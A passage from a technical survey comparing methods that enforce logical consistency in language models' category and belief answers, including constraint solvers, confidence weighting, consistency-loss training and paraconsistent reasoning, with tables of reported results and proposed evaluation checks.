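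With entailment relations alone, Macaw-Large's F1 was 82.7, slightly below its raw score, while contradiction relations alone raised it to 89.2. This is consistent with a model that answers yes too often. But entailments helped Macaw-3B more than contradictions did, so the pattern is not general.

Mitchell and colleagues also had to correct how the solver handled entailments. "X is a dog" entails many other statements, and if the model wrongly labels a few of them false, the solver can minimise its total penalty by labelling "X is a dog" false too, even when most of the others are true. The researchers changed the weights to favour outcomes in which both a statement and what follows from it are true. For Macaw-3B, this raised F1 from 88.6 to 93.1, more than half of the total improvement.

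Even so, more than a quarter of ConCoRD's changes to Macaw-3B's answers introduced errors. It corrected 723 wrong answers but made 277 correct ones wrong.

ConCoRD compares statements two at a time. It can find that "a poodle is a dog" entails "a poodle is an animal", but the link from dog to animal comes from the second model. As with BeliefBank, the model under test may never have been asked about that link.

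### REFLEX: rules from the model itself

In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had the model produce its own rules. Their system, REFLEX, works backwards from each possible answer to a question. To support "giraffes give live birth", the model might generate the statements that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. The system then prompts the model to judge whether each statement is true and whether together they imply the answer. It repeats this process for the new statements and adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. The resulting network averages more than 350 statements and 80 rules per question.

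These rules can have several conditions, so REFLEX can represent a full is-a chain in the model's own answers. To resolve conflicts, a MaxSAT solver first finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty. REFLEX then discards any rule that the new answers still break, so the remaining answers and rules are consistent. If a model answers yes, yes, no about a poodle and gives the linking rule a low score, REFLEX can keep all three answers and drop the rule.

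The researchers tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice science questions with Entailer, a model of 11 billion parameters.

| Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, while accuracy barely changed. BeliefBank and ConCoRD had both improved accuracy considerably, but their rules came from outside the model. The comparison is imperfect because the questions and models also differ, but it suggests that much of the earlier gain came from outside knowledge. Rules that a model writes for itself can reveal conflicting answers without giving the solver much help in deciding which are correct.

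Most of the gain in consistency came from the rules about negation. On a development set, the full system's consistency was 96.1, which fell to 90.4 without these rules and to 93.8 without the implications.

The researchers also examined 50 questions that REFLEX had answered wrongly. In about 30%, the model had not produced an important rule. In another 30%, a wrong answer remained because the model had assigned it high confidence or the evidence against it was weak. For example, Entailer assigned high confidence to the statements that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water. REFLEX therefore changed a correct answer to the false conclusion that river deltas always provide fresh water.

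About 10% of the failures involved bad rules, often from confusion between "some" and "all". From "some animals catch their prey with trickery" and "a spider is a kind of animal", the model inferred that spiders catch their prey with trickery. A solver applies such a rule like any other, so a tester who has not defined "is a" can end up enforcing a generic statement as if it had no exceptions.

### Later solvers

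Work from 2025 and 2026 has applied the same idea to newer models. The study closest to is-a chains is *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which had a model arrange between 11 and 50 WordNet terms in a taxonomy. Its system, AbsCon, collects ten such taxonomies and records how often each parent link appears. A solver then builds the most probable taxonomy that has no loops, a single top category, and exactly one parent for every other term.

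The table compares AbsCon with a single answer and with a majority vote on each link. Each cell gives the F1 for parent links, followed by the percentage of taxonomies that met the three rules.

| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | AbsCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.2 / 78 | 54.3 / 64 | 73.8 / 100 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7 / 83 | 64.0 / 75 | 75.9 / 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8 / 65 | 44.6 / 65 | 68.8 / 100 |
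| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.1 / 95 | 63.1 / 80 | 75.9 / 100 |

Voting did worse than a single answer because it dropped too many links. Suppose four of the ten taxonomies place "whale" under "mammal", three under "fish" and three directly under "animal". No link has a majority, so the vote leaves "whale" without a parent. AbsCon has to assign a parent, so it uses "mammal", the most frequent one.

A finished taxonomy of this kind cannot contain a broken chain, since every indirect link follows from the direct ones. But Chen and colleagues did not ask the models about the indirect links separately, so the models' answers might still have contradicted some of them. The one-parent rule is also a convention, since a poodle can reasonably be both a dog and a pet.

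In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) tested a solver on sets of related questions about a written case, such as a schedule or an access policy. After each answer, the solver checks whether everything so far can be true together. If not, it identifies a small group of conflicting answers and lets the model revise them. If two attempts fail, the latest answer becomes "unknown".

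With DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets free of contradictions rose from 56% to 94%, and accuracy on single questions rose from 80% to 85%. Taking the majority of 20 sampled answers to each question gave slightly higher accuracy, 86%, but it took longer and left only 63% of the sets free of contradictions. Voting treats each question separately, so the winning answers can still contradict each other.

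As in BeliefBank, the solver's rules came from outside the model, here from the written case, and the same rules determined the consistency score. The repair favors keeping earlier answers and changing the latest one, regardless of confidence. If a model first answered that a poodle is not an animal, the repair would favor that mistake over a later, correct answer that a poodle is a dog.

Repairs that treat all answers equally also have limits. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to compare pairs of items, such as which of two people was born first or which of two US states lies further east. One of their repairs finds an order that fits most of the answers and reverses those that contradict it. Another places the items on a line and moves them until their positions contradict as few answers as possible. The repaired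 map of the states resembled the real one for GPT-4o, whose answers were only 1% to 2% inconsistent, but was close to random for Qwen2 7B, whose east-west answers were 74% inconsistent. Lin and colleagues conclude that such repairs recover the truth when errors are sparse.

### Belief stores for agents

AI agents that work over many sessions also keep external records, and some of these records borrow from truth maintenance systems, a technique from the 1970s and 1980s. Such a system stores the reasons for each statement and withdraws it when those reasons fail. If "a poodle is an animal" rests only on "a poodle is a dog", withdrawing the second statement also withdraws the first. The first statement is then treated as unsupported, not as false. A MaxSAT solver, by contrast, has to label every sentence true or false.

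*Grounded Continuation* (2026) applies this to conversations, checking at each turn whether the model's next output is still supported by what the conversation has established. When the system had the correct dependencies, it found every statement that a withdrawal affected, directly or indirectly. *PACMI* (2026) does something similar for agents' memories, but gives each memory a degree of validity instead of keeping or rejecting it. The language model has to judge how new evidence affects old memories, and it can make mistakes in doing so.

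Other systems report contradictions back to the model. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a program translates an agent's stated beliefs into logic, a solver checks them for contradictions, and the agent receives an explanation of any contradictions in ordinary language.

A store also needs a policy for corrections from users. The store in *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) accepts a correction if the claim being corrected is stored with confidence below 0.75 or if a reference source supports the correction. In the chain above, a user could overturn "X is not an animal", stored at 0.6, but would need a reference source to overturn "X is a dog", stored at 0.9, even if that claim were wrong.

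### What a solver assumes about confidence

All of the weighted systems depend on confidence meaning something. The ideal is calibration, where answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If the confidences are calibrated and the errors are independent, probability theory gives the correct price for changing an answer with confidence $p$:

$$\text{price} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

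When the solver uses these penalties and may not break the rules, the set of changes with the lowest total penalty gives the most probable set of answers. ConCoRD and AbsCon both use forms of this penalty, while BeliefBank uses the confidence itself, multiplied by $\lambda$.

| Confidence | BeliefBank's price ($\lambda = 1$) | Logarithmic price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
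| 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.60 |

BeliefBank applies a half-point penalty for changing an answer when the model's confidence in it is 0.5, but the penalty should be zero because both answers are equally likely. The penalty is also almost the same at 0.9 and 0.99, even though an answer at 0.99 is one-tenth as likely to be wrong.

The choice of weights can change which answers the solver revises. Suppose a model answers that X is a dog with confidence 0.9, but denies that X is a mammal and that X is an animal, each with confidence 0.6. Under BeliefBank's weights, the two denials total 1.2 and "dog" has 0.9, so the solver denies that X is a dog. Under the logarithmic weights, the denials total 0.81 and "dog" has 2.20, so the solver accepts all three categories. If the confidences are calibrated and independent, the second outcome is four times as probable as the first (0.9 × 0.4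 × 0.4 against 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6).

In practice the confidences may be neither independent nor well calibrated. The two denials could have a single cause, such as a tendency to answer no to questions about X, and the solver would then count one mistake twice. Raw scores can also be too extreme. Entailer's tended towards 0 or 1, so the REFLEX researchers rescaled them. If every answer had a confidence of 0.99, a solver would only be counting answers, and it would have no basis for choosing which answer to change when two conflict.

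*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory that stores each fact as a probability and updates it with new evidence. On a standard benchmark with few contradictions, this did no better than keeping the latest statement. The probabilities helped on a test with more contradictions, but only after each observation was given a reliability estimate based on expressions of certainty or doubt in the text.

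### Weights from repeated sampling

When a tester cannot read a model's probabilities, repeated questions offer another source of weights. If $k$ of $n$ answers are the same, a tester can use

$$\text{weight} = \log\frac{k + \tfrac12}{n - k + \tfrac12}$$

The halves keep the weight finite when all the answers agree. With 40 answers, a unanimous result has a weight of 4.4.

Varying the wording provides the main advantage over a single confidence score. Suppose 36 of a model's 40 answers affirm "X is a dog", a weight of 2.09, while 38 of 40 answers to a single wording deny that X is an animal, a weight of 2.73. The solver would change the answer about dogs because it has the lower weight. If the 40 answers about animals are instead split evenly across eight wordings and only 24 are denials, their weight falls to 0.40, and the solver changes the answer about animals.

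AbsCon shows that counts can work as weights, although it repeats a single prompt. Its quality stopped improving after five to eight samples. For Llama 3.1 8B on the WordNet terms, quality declined slightly with more samples. Chen and colleagues suspect that small models repeat common mistakes, which then dominate the count.

A tester could also weight each sampled answer by the model's confidence in it, as *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) does, so that a few high-confidence answers can outweigh a larger number of low-confidence ones. *CITE* (2026) offers a statistical test that lets the tester stop sampling as soon as the most frequent answer is clear, though the test doesn't check whether that answer is correct. In one set of results, it certified the most frequent answer within 64 samples in about 72% of runs, and those runs stopped after 22 samples on average.

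Frequency is a poor guide to correctness when a model leans towards yes. Suppose a quarter of the test statements are true. With Macaw's precision and recall, its yes answers would be right 54% of the time and its no answers about 99% of the time. The solver should then give a yes much less weight than an equally frequent no. The tester can estimate the difference in reliability from separate questions with known answers, but those questions must resemble the ones under test. Macaw wrongly answered yes to absurd statements about bathrooms, and including those errors in the estimate would make the solver too quick to deny that a poodle is a dog.

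The tester should also take care with word senses. Suppose the yes-rates for a chain are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, which a mixture of coherent taxonomies can produce. A solver that has to give one answer to each question will deny one of the first two links, and the choice is arbitrary because their weights are equal. To avoid repairing taxonomies that were already coherent, the tester should fix the definitions first, then collect the weights and run the solver separately for each definition.

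## Does enforced consistency repair the taxonomy or hide the fault?

After a solver changes "a poodle is not an animal" to "a poodle is an animal", the system's answers no longer contain a broken chain. The language model is unchanged, though, and querying it directly will probably produce the original answer again. The solver has repaired the taxonomy if "the taxonomy" means the answers users see, but not if it means whatever in the model produces its raw answers.

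### Repair and concealment

A change counts as a repair if it also appears where nobody enforced a constraint, and as concealment if it disappears without the enforcing layer. By this test, the solvers in BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX conceal a model's faults, because the raw answers return when the solver is removed.

Enforcing consistency through training adds no removable layer, but it can still hide the fault if it changes only the model's answers to the questions used in training. A model might learn to say that poodles are animals but still deny it when the question is worded differently, or treat poodles as something other than animals.

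The solver's work could still reasonably be called repair. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in saying an animal or a machine has beliefs when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Someone who uses a model only through a solver can best predict the system's behaviour from the corrected answers. On this view, those answers are the system's beliefs, even if some of them are stored outside the neural network. People also use notes and reference books to correct themselves.

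One objection to enforced consistency is that it doesn't help when the model is used without the solver. Hase and colleagues point out that adding stored answers to a prompt, as BeliefBank does, leaves the model's weights unchanged and so has no effect on its other outputs. The same model may be used to write a pet policy or sort products into departments, and nobody will have written constraints for those tasks. Another objection is that an auditor who sees only the corrected answers will find no broken chains, and so will have no reason to look for the same fault elsewhere.

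Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different systems. Correcting the answers is enough if every use of the taxonomy goes through the solver. But if the model is also used without the solver, its raw answers matter, and only changing the model can repair them. Consistency training is meant to do this, so it is the better test of whether enforcement can change the model itself.

### A loss that rewards consistency

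A loss is a number that measures how bad a model's outputs are, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. The usual loss compares each answer with a correct one. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, instead use a loss that depends on whether several answers are logically consistent with each other. They call the resulting models LoCo-LMs.

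The method reads the model's probability of "yes" for each question that a constraint mentions. It then adds up the probabilities of all the answer patterns that satisfy the constraint, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. For a chain, only the pattern yes, yes, no violates transitivity. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the probabilities of yes, the loss is

$$L = -\log\big(1 - p_1\,p_2\,(1 - p_3)\big)$$

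Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "a poodle is a dog", 0.9 to "a dog is an animal" and 0.3 to "a poodle is an animal". The probability that the first two statements are true and the third is false is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.567, so the constraint holds with probability 0.433 and the loss is 0.84.

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) note in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* that training on this loss alone can make a model less accurate. A rule also holds when its condition is false, so the model can reduce the loss by rejecting a true condition. To prevent this, they combine the rule with known facts. If the first two links are known to be true, the only acceptable pattern is yes, yes, yes, and the loss becomes $-\log(p_1 p_2 p_3)$. The table compares the two versions.

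| Probabilities of yes | Loss from the rule alone | Loss with both links known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 (at the start) | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 (accepts that a poodle is an animal) | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 (denies that a poodle is a dog) | 0.07 | 3.61 |

With the rule alone, the loss is slightly lower when the model denies that a poodle is a dog than when it accepts that a poodle is an animal. When the known facts are included, accepting that a poodle is an animal gives the lower loss.

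The rule alone pushes the model in a direction that depends on how confident the model is in each answer. The pressure on each answer is proportional to the probability of the opposite answer. In this example that probability is 0.1 for each link and 0.3 for the conclusion, so the pressure to accept "a poodle is an animal" is three times as strong as the pressure to reject either link. If $p_3$ were 0.05, the pressure to reject each link would be twice as strong as the pressure to accept the conclusion. The loss therefore mostly changes the answers the model is least sure of, much as a solver does.

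The formula multiplies the probabilities as if the answers were independent, which penalises some models that may be coherent. Yes-rates of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 can come from a mixture of taxonomies with no broken chains, but the loss assigns a broken chain a probability of 0.29. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption can bias what the model learns.

### Seven training subjects and 85 new ones

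Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw-Large on the BeliefBank data. The training set had 1,072 facts about an albatross, an adder, an ant, an ape, a cypress, a daffodil and a computer. The test set had 12,636 facts about 85 other animals and plants, including poodles. The rules were implications with a single condition, such as "if X is a bird, then X is an animal". They did not query the model about the middle link, "a bird is an animal", during training, so they enforced only part of each chain.

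Of the training facts, 796 could serve as the condition of a rule and 276 appeared only as conclusions. In the main experiment, LoCo training used the condition facts and the rules, and the model had to infer the conclusions. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of Macaw with the usual loss, either on the condition facts or on random samples of all the facts. The table gives results for the 85 new subjects, with consistency measured against the model's own answers.

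| Method | F1, conditions | F1, conclusions | F1, all facts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD | – | – | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Usual loss, condition facts | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| LoCo loss, condition facts | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Usual loss, 10% of all facts | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| LoCo loss, 10% of all facts | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
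| Usual loss, 75% of all facts | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LoCo loss, 75% of all facts | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With the condition facts, the LoCo model beat ConCoRD on both accuracy and consistency. It also needs no solver when it answers, and it finished the evaluation in about 40 minutes, while ConCoRD took 61. Since no program corrected its answers about the new subjects, this result meets part of the test for repair.

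However, the new subjects did not come with new rules. The training and test sets each contained about 2,000 rule applications per subject, drawn from a list of 2,224 rules, so the model had already been trained on nearly all the tested rules with other subjects. ConCoRD had no such training, because it gets its rules from a second model.

The contrast with the usual loss is also less clear than it looks. About 90% of the facts are false statements, and the model trained on condition facts with the usual loss learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. The LoCo model was trained on the same facts, but it could also learn from the rules which conclusions were true. With 10% of all the facts, including conclusions, the usual loss produced a slightly more accurate model than the LoCo loss did. With 75%, it produced an equally consistent one without any training on consistency.

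Calanzone and colleagues suggest that the training carried over because the new subjects resemble the old ones. After learning that an albatross is an animal, a model may extend this to a robin because the two words are alike, without using the rule about birds. In their earlier paper, they conclude that such training can impose structure on a model's "conceptual space". But they measured the model's answers and the similarity between words. Even finding the taxonomy in a model's vectors would not show that the model uses it.

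### Where the training did not carry over

The second experiment tested transfer to other types of rules. Calanzone and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023: one on implications, one on negation, and one on both. Negation requires opposite answers to "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". The table gives results for the new subjects, averaged over four prompts. In a reverse implication, if the conclusion is false, the condition must be false too. For example, if something is not a living thing, it is not an organism.

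| Llama 2 7B | F1 | Implication | Reverse implication | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Trained on negation | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Trained on implication | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Trained on both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The version trained on implication had almost perfect scores for implication and accuracy, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Since it distinguished true statements from false ones, it had apparently learned to ignore the word "not". The original model gave the same answer to both less often, so training on implication made the model worse at negation.

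Training on both rules produced the best average but somewhat reduced accuracy and consistency on implications. Calanzone and colleagues therefore recommend training on the constraints that matter for the intended use, or on all of them when in doubt. That advice is sensible, but it implies that a developer cannot assume consistency will spread to rules left out of training.

The results for separate prompts show how narrow a change can be. The four prompts differed only in the answer words the model had to use. Training alternated between two pairs of answer words, apparently true/false and yes/no.

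| Negation consistency | true/false | yes/no | correct/incorrect | right/wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on negation | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Trained on both rules | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The version trained only on negation lost all of its improvement when the answer words changed. By the criterion above, its training had hidden the fault, even though no solver was used. The version trained on both rules kept most of its improvement, which is the study's best evidence that training can change more than the answers to the trained prompts.

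Calanzone and colleagues also tested the Llama models on EntailmentBank, a set of science arguments in which several statements together imply another. The version trained on implication scored 0.98 at every depth of argument, while the original model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.63. They take this as a sign that the training generalised to new constraints of the same type.

The answers suggest a simpler explanation. All 2,635 statements in the test are true, so a model that always says yes scores perfectly. When asked for yes or no, the trained model said yes 2,557 times and never said no (the other 78 answers were invalid). When asked for true or false, it said false 194 times. The version trained on negation had never practised implications, but it scored 0.99 with yes/no because it too never said no. With true/false, it scored between 0.03 and 0.05.

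The training also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose from 52.3 to 62.2 in the version trained on both rules. Calanzone and colleagues do not regard this increase as harmful, and training with the usual loss raised perplexity much further, to 116.9.

### Training on data without conflicts

Another approach removes contradictions from the training data and then trains with the usual loss. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this for preferences, such as which of two summaries is better. People's preferences often conflict, and a model may learn the conflicts.

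The REPAIR method first ranks the items by score, which is an item's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it took part in. It then generates a new set of comparisons that all agree with the ranking. Suppose summary A beats B twice, B beats C once and C beats A once. The scores are 1/3 for A, 0 for C and −1/3 for B, so in the new data A beats C and C beats B. This removes the cycle, but the new data can still be wrong, and it reverses two of the four original judgments when reversing only C's win over A would have been enough.

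Liu and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 14,800 comparisons to simulate noise and trained Llama 3 8B on different versions of the data. They tested the models on new summaries, with no solver or ranking step to correct the results. They measured transitivity as the percentage of random sets of five summaries in which the model's preferences contained no cycle.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Same choice in either order | Consistent under negation |
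|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Comparisons without conflicts | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| The same, plus negated questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Transitivity improved on items that the model had never seen, so training did more than correct particular answers. Most of the 14.3-point improvement came from training on the task, even with noisy labels, and removing the conflicts added the other 3.5 points. The new data set was also twice as large, but Liu and colleagues report that consistency still improved when they cut it to the original size. The findings were similar on a second data set, about ranking search results.

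As with LoCo training, the improvement did not extend to another rule. A model should reverse its choice when asked which summary is worse instead of which is better, but training on ordinary comparisons made it do so slightly less often. Training avoided this decline only when the data included questions about which summary is worse.

Removing the conflicts made the model's choices more consistent, but they did not agree with people's more often. REFLEX's answers also became more consistent without becoming more accurate. Part of the change may also come from reduced noise. Among the untrained models, Liu and colleagues found higher transitivity in those that more often gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, but they did not measure whether training made a model's answers more repeatable. Like the other studies of preferences, this one is only indirect evidence about taxonomies.

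### Does a new category bring its properties?

If a model really places poodles among animals, it should also expect poodles to breathe and need food. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) tested this inheritance of properties by giving Llama 2 7B false category memberships. They might, for example, assign cobras to the category of dogs and then ask whether cobras bark.

They made 976 such changes with three methods. Fine-tuning trained the model further on the new membership. ROME, a technique for editing single facts, changed a small part of the model's weights. The third method only added a prompt instruction to imagine that the subject belonged to the new category. None of the methods gave the model information about the category's properties. Nineteen people answered similar questions after the same instruction.

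| Correct answers | Before the change | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | – |
| Properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Properties that both categories share | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Guessing would answer about 25% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. After fine-tuning, the model nearly always named the new category, but it did no better than guessing on the properties that follow from it. ROME and the prompt did better, but still only about half as well as people.

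The shared properties are weaker evidence of inheritance because the model already got most of them right before the edit. If a tester edited the model to classify a cobra as a dog and then asked only whether a cobra has eyes, they would conclude that the edit had worked well.

Correcting a model's real mistake should be easier than editing it to classify a cobra as a dog. A model that fails to classify poodles as animals has probably still learned that they breathe and eat, so the correction fits those facts. Powell and colleagues offer some support for this, since unusual subjects, which appeared less in the model's training data, were slightly easier to edit. With ROME, properties changed correctly for 45% of unusual subjects and 40% of typical ones.

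Hase and colleagues corrected real mistakes in models with about 100 million parameters. They almost always succeeded in changing a wrong answer, such as "a viper is not a vertebrate". The model's accuracy on questions that depended on the corrected answer, such as whether a viper has a brain, then rose from 58% to between 72% and 76%. When they made ten corrections in a row, this accuracy was between 49% and 61%.

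The connections between answers were also irregular. Hase and colleagues looked for cases in which changing answer A altered answer B, and changing B altered answer C. In the data about vipers and similar subjects, changing A altered C in only 24% of these cases. These models and Llama 2 7B are tiny by current standards, but both studies show that a correct category answer is poor evidence for the answers that should follow from it.

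Of these studies, the one by Calanzone and colleagues comes closest to showing repair along an is-a link. They gave Llama 2 7B consistency training on the properties of six broad categories (human, dog, cat, mammal, car and boat), then tested whether it applied those properties to 432 subcategories. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72, and self-consistency on implications rose from 0.63 to 0.80.

The evidence is still incomplete, because the researchers assumed, without checking, that the model accepted each subcategory's link to its category. Consistency on reverse implications fell from 0.84 to 0.59. The model also gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 58% of the time, so a tendency to answer yes could account for some of the improvement.

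### Five checks

These results suggest five checks for any method that claims to make a taxonomy consistent.

1. **Unenforced constraints.** The tester withholds some chains and some types of rule from the method, then measures violations on them. For a solver, the tester also removes the solver and asks the model directly.
2. **New wordings.** The tester changes the phrasing of the questions and the words the model has to answer with.
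3. **Property inheritance.** For each is-a answer that changed, the tester asks about properties that follow from the new category but not from the old answer.
4. **Accuracy of the changed answers.** The tester counts how many changes corrected an error and how many introduced one. An overall score can hide a large number of both.
5. **Raw yes-rates before and after.** The tester samples the model repeatedly without any enforcement, including on questions whose correct answer is no.

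The last check is necessary because a small change in probability can reverse an answer. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study, which counted a belief as updated when the model's output changed. If training raises the yes-rate for "Is a poodle an animal?" from 0.45 to 0.55, the answer under greedy decoding will change from no to yes and the error will appear completely fixed. Rewording the question can have the same effect. With yes-rates of 0.9 for the two links, the model would still accept both links and deny the conclusion in 36% of sampled runs, down from 45%.

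The checks work best together. The table shows invented yes-rates for a model before training and for three possible results of training it on the poodle chain.

| Question | Before | Narrow fix | Repair | Habit of saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a poodle an animal? | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same question in new words | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Is a maple a plant? (a withheld chain) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
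| Is a poodle made of cells? | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Is a poodle a plant? | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

The three results look the same in the first row, which is the only row that a score on the trained constraints would reflect. Only the last row reveals a habit of saying yes, because that habit passes every other check. Repair can also be partial. If the poodle's properties change but the maple stays where it was, the training has repaired the entry for poodles without changing the rest of the taxonomy.

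The published evidence covers these checks unevenly.

| Work | Unenforced constraints | New wordings | Property inheritance | Accuracy of changed answers | Raw yes-rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | no | no | enforced rules only | overall score, with examples | no |
| ConCoRD | partly: scored on rules its solver did not use | no | no separate test | yes: corrections and new errors counted | no |
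| REFLEX | no | no | no | overall score, with examples | no |
| Calanzone and colleagues | yes: other types of rule | answer words only | yes | overall score | no |
| Liu and colleagues | yes: negation | order of options only | does not apply | overall agreement with people | no |
| Powell and colleagues | no constraints enforced | reversed questions | yes | does not apply: the new categories were false | no |

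The missing yes-rates are the most serious gap, because without them researchers cannot tell whether they have changed a firm answer or tipped an uncertain one. Measuring them would not be difficult, since all the models these researchers trained were open and could be sampled as often as needed.

### Three causes, one correction

Enforcement responds to the pattern "yes, yes, no" regardless of its cause. The next table shows three chains with invented yes-rates. For each chain, the solver receives one answer per question and changes the last answer.

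| Chain | Cause of the break | Raw yes-rates | Answers received | Answers after enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salmon, fish, animal | sampling noise | 0.95, 0.95, 0.80 | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, yes |
| car seat, chair, furniture | generic reading | 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, yes |
| poodle, dog, animal | stable incoherence | 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, yes |

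The solver corrected the model's answer about the salmon, but the model would usually have got it right if asked again, so the taxonomy needed no repair. The answer about the poodle was a real error, which remains in the model even though the solver corrected the answer.

The car seat is the worst case. The model answered that a car seat is a chair, that chairs are furniture, and that a car seat is not furniture. These answers were compatible because the model treated "chairs are furniture" as allowing exceptions. The solver's constraint wrongly applied the rule to every chair, which produced the false answer that a car seat is furniture. Changing one of the other answers would not have been better, since that would have meant denying that a car seat is a chair or that chairs are furniture.

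Training with the LoCo loss has the same weakness. The loss is 0.20 for the salmon and 1.67 for both the car seat and the poodle, so it is less sensitive to noise than a solver that uses single answers, but it cannot distinguish a generic reading from a contradiction. It also pushes the model to be more certain about the salmon, which would make the answers look more consistent without changing the taxonomy.

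After enforcement, all three chains have the same answers, so a tester can't tell from them what caused the breaks. The tester therefore has to diagnose the breaks before enforcement and keep the raw answers, which take little space to store. Keeping them addresses the objection that enforcement destroys evidence, but not the objection that the model still acts on its old structure.

### Keeping the contradiction on record

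A system can also leave a contradiction unresolved and keep reasoning. Classical logic does not allow this, because any statement follows from a contradiction. If "a poodle is an animal" is true, then "a poodle is an animal or the moon is made of cheese" is also true. If "a poodle is an animal" is also false, the second half must be true, so the moon is made of cheese. A paraconsistent logic blocks such arguments, so a contradiction about poodles does not affect conclusions about the moon.

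In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) connect a logic of this kind to a language model. For each statement, their system asks the model whether it can verify the statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. The system repeats each question and takes the majority answer.

| Can the model verify it? | Can the model refute it? | Verdict |
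|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | conflicting evidence |
| no | no | not enough evidence |

The system stores each verdict permanently, so a statement's status does not change halfway through an argument. Allen and colleagues prove that when a model supplies the verdicts, the logic can still derive every conclusion that follows from the premises and no others, but this does not make the verdicts themselves correct.

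The researchers tested the verdicts of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 800 question-answer pairs from two benchmarks; half of the answers were correct. The new method raised F1 by an average of about six points over simply asking whether the answer was true. But it gave a definite verdict on only about 54% of the pairs, while the simpler method judged them all. It also used about twice as many tokens and took 2.6 to 3 times as long.

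The gain in F1 is hard to interpret because it compares the method's score on only the pairs it judged with the simpler method's score on all of them. Skipping difficult pairs tends to raise any method's score. A fairer comparison would let the simpler method skip the same number of pairs, starting with those where its repeated answers disagreed most.

About 30% of the verdicts were "conflicting evidence". That figure may reflect how models respond to the two prompts as much as contradictions in their knowledge, because a model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked will both verify and refute the same statement. In one set of results, GPT models produced conflicting evidence for 59% of the pairs and Claude models for 20%.

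In an example using a taxonomy of medicines, Allen and colleagues gave the system 200 facts about individual drugs and 28 general rules, some of them deliberately false. The system inferred that Valium is not addictive from the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine and the false rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive. GPT-4o refuted this conclusion. The system recorded both the conclusion and the refutation and went on reasoning about other drugs, whereas a solver would have had to change something to restore consistency.

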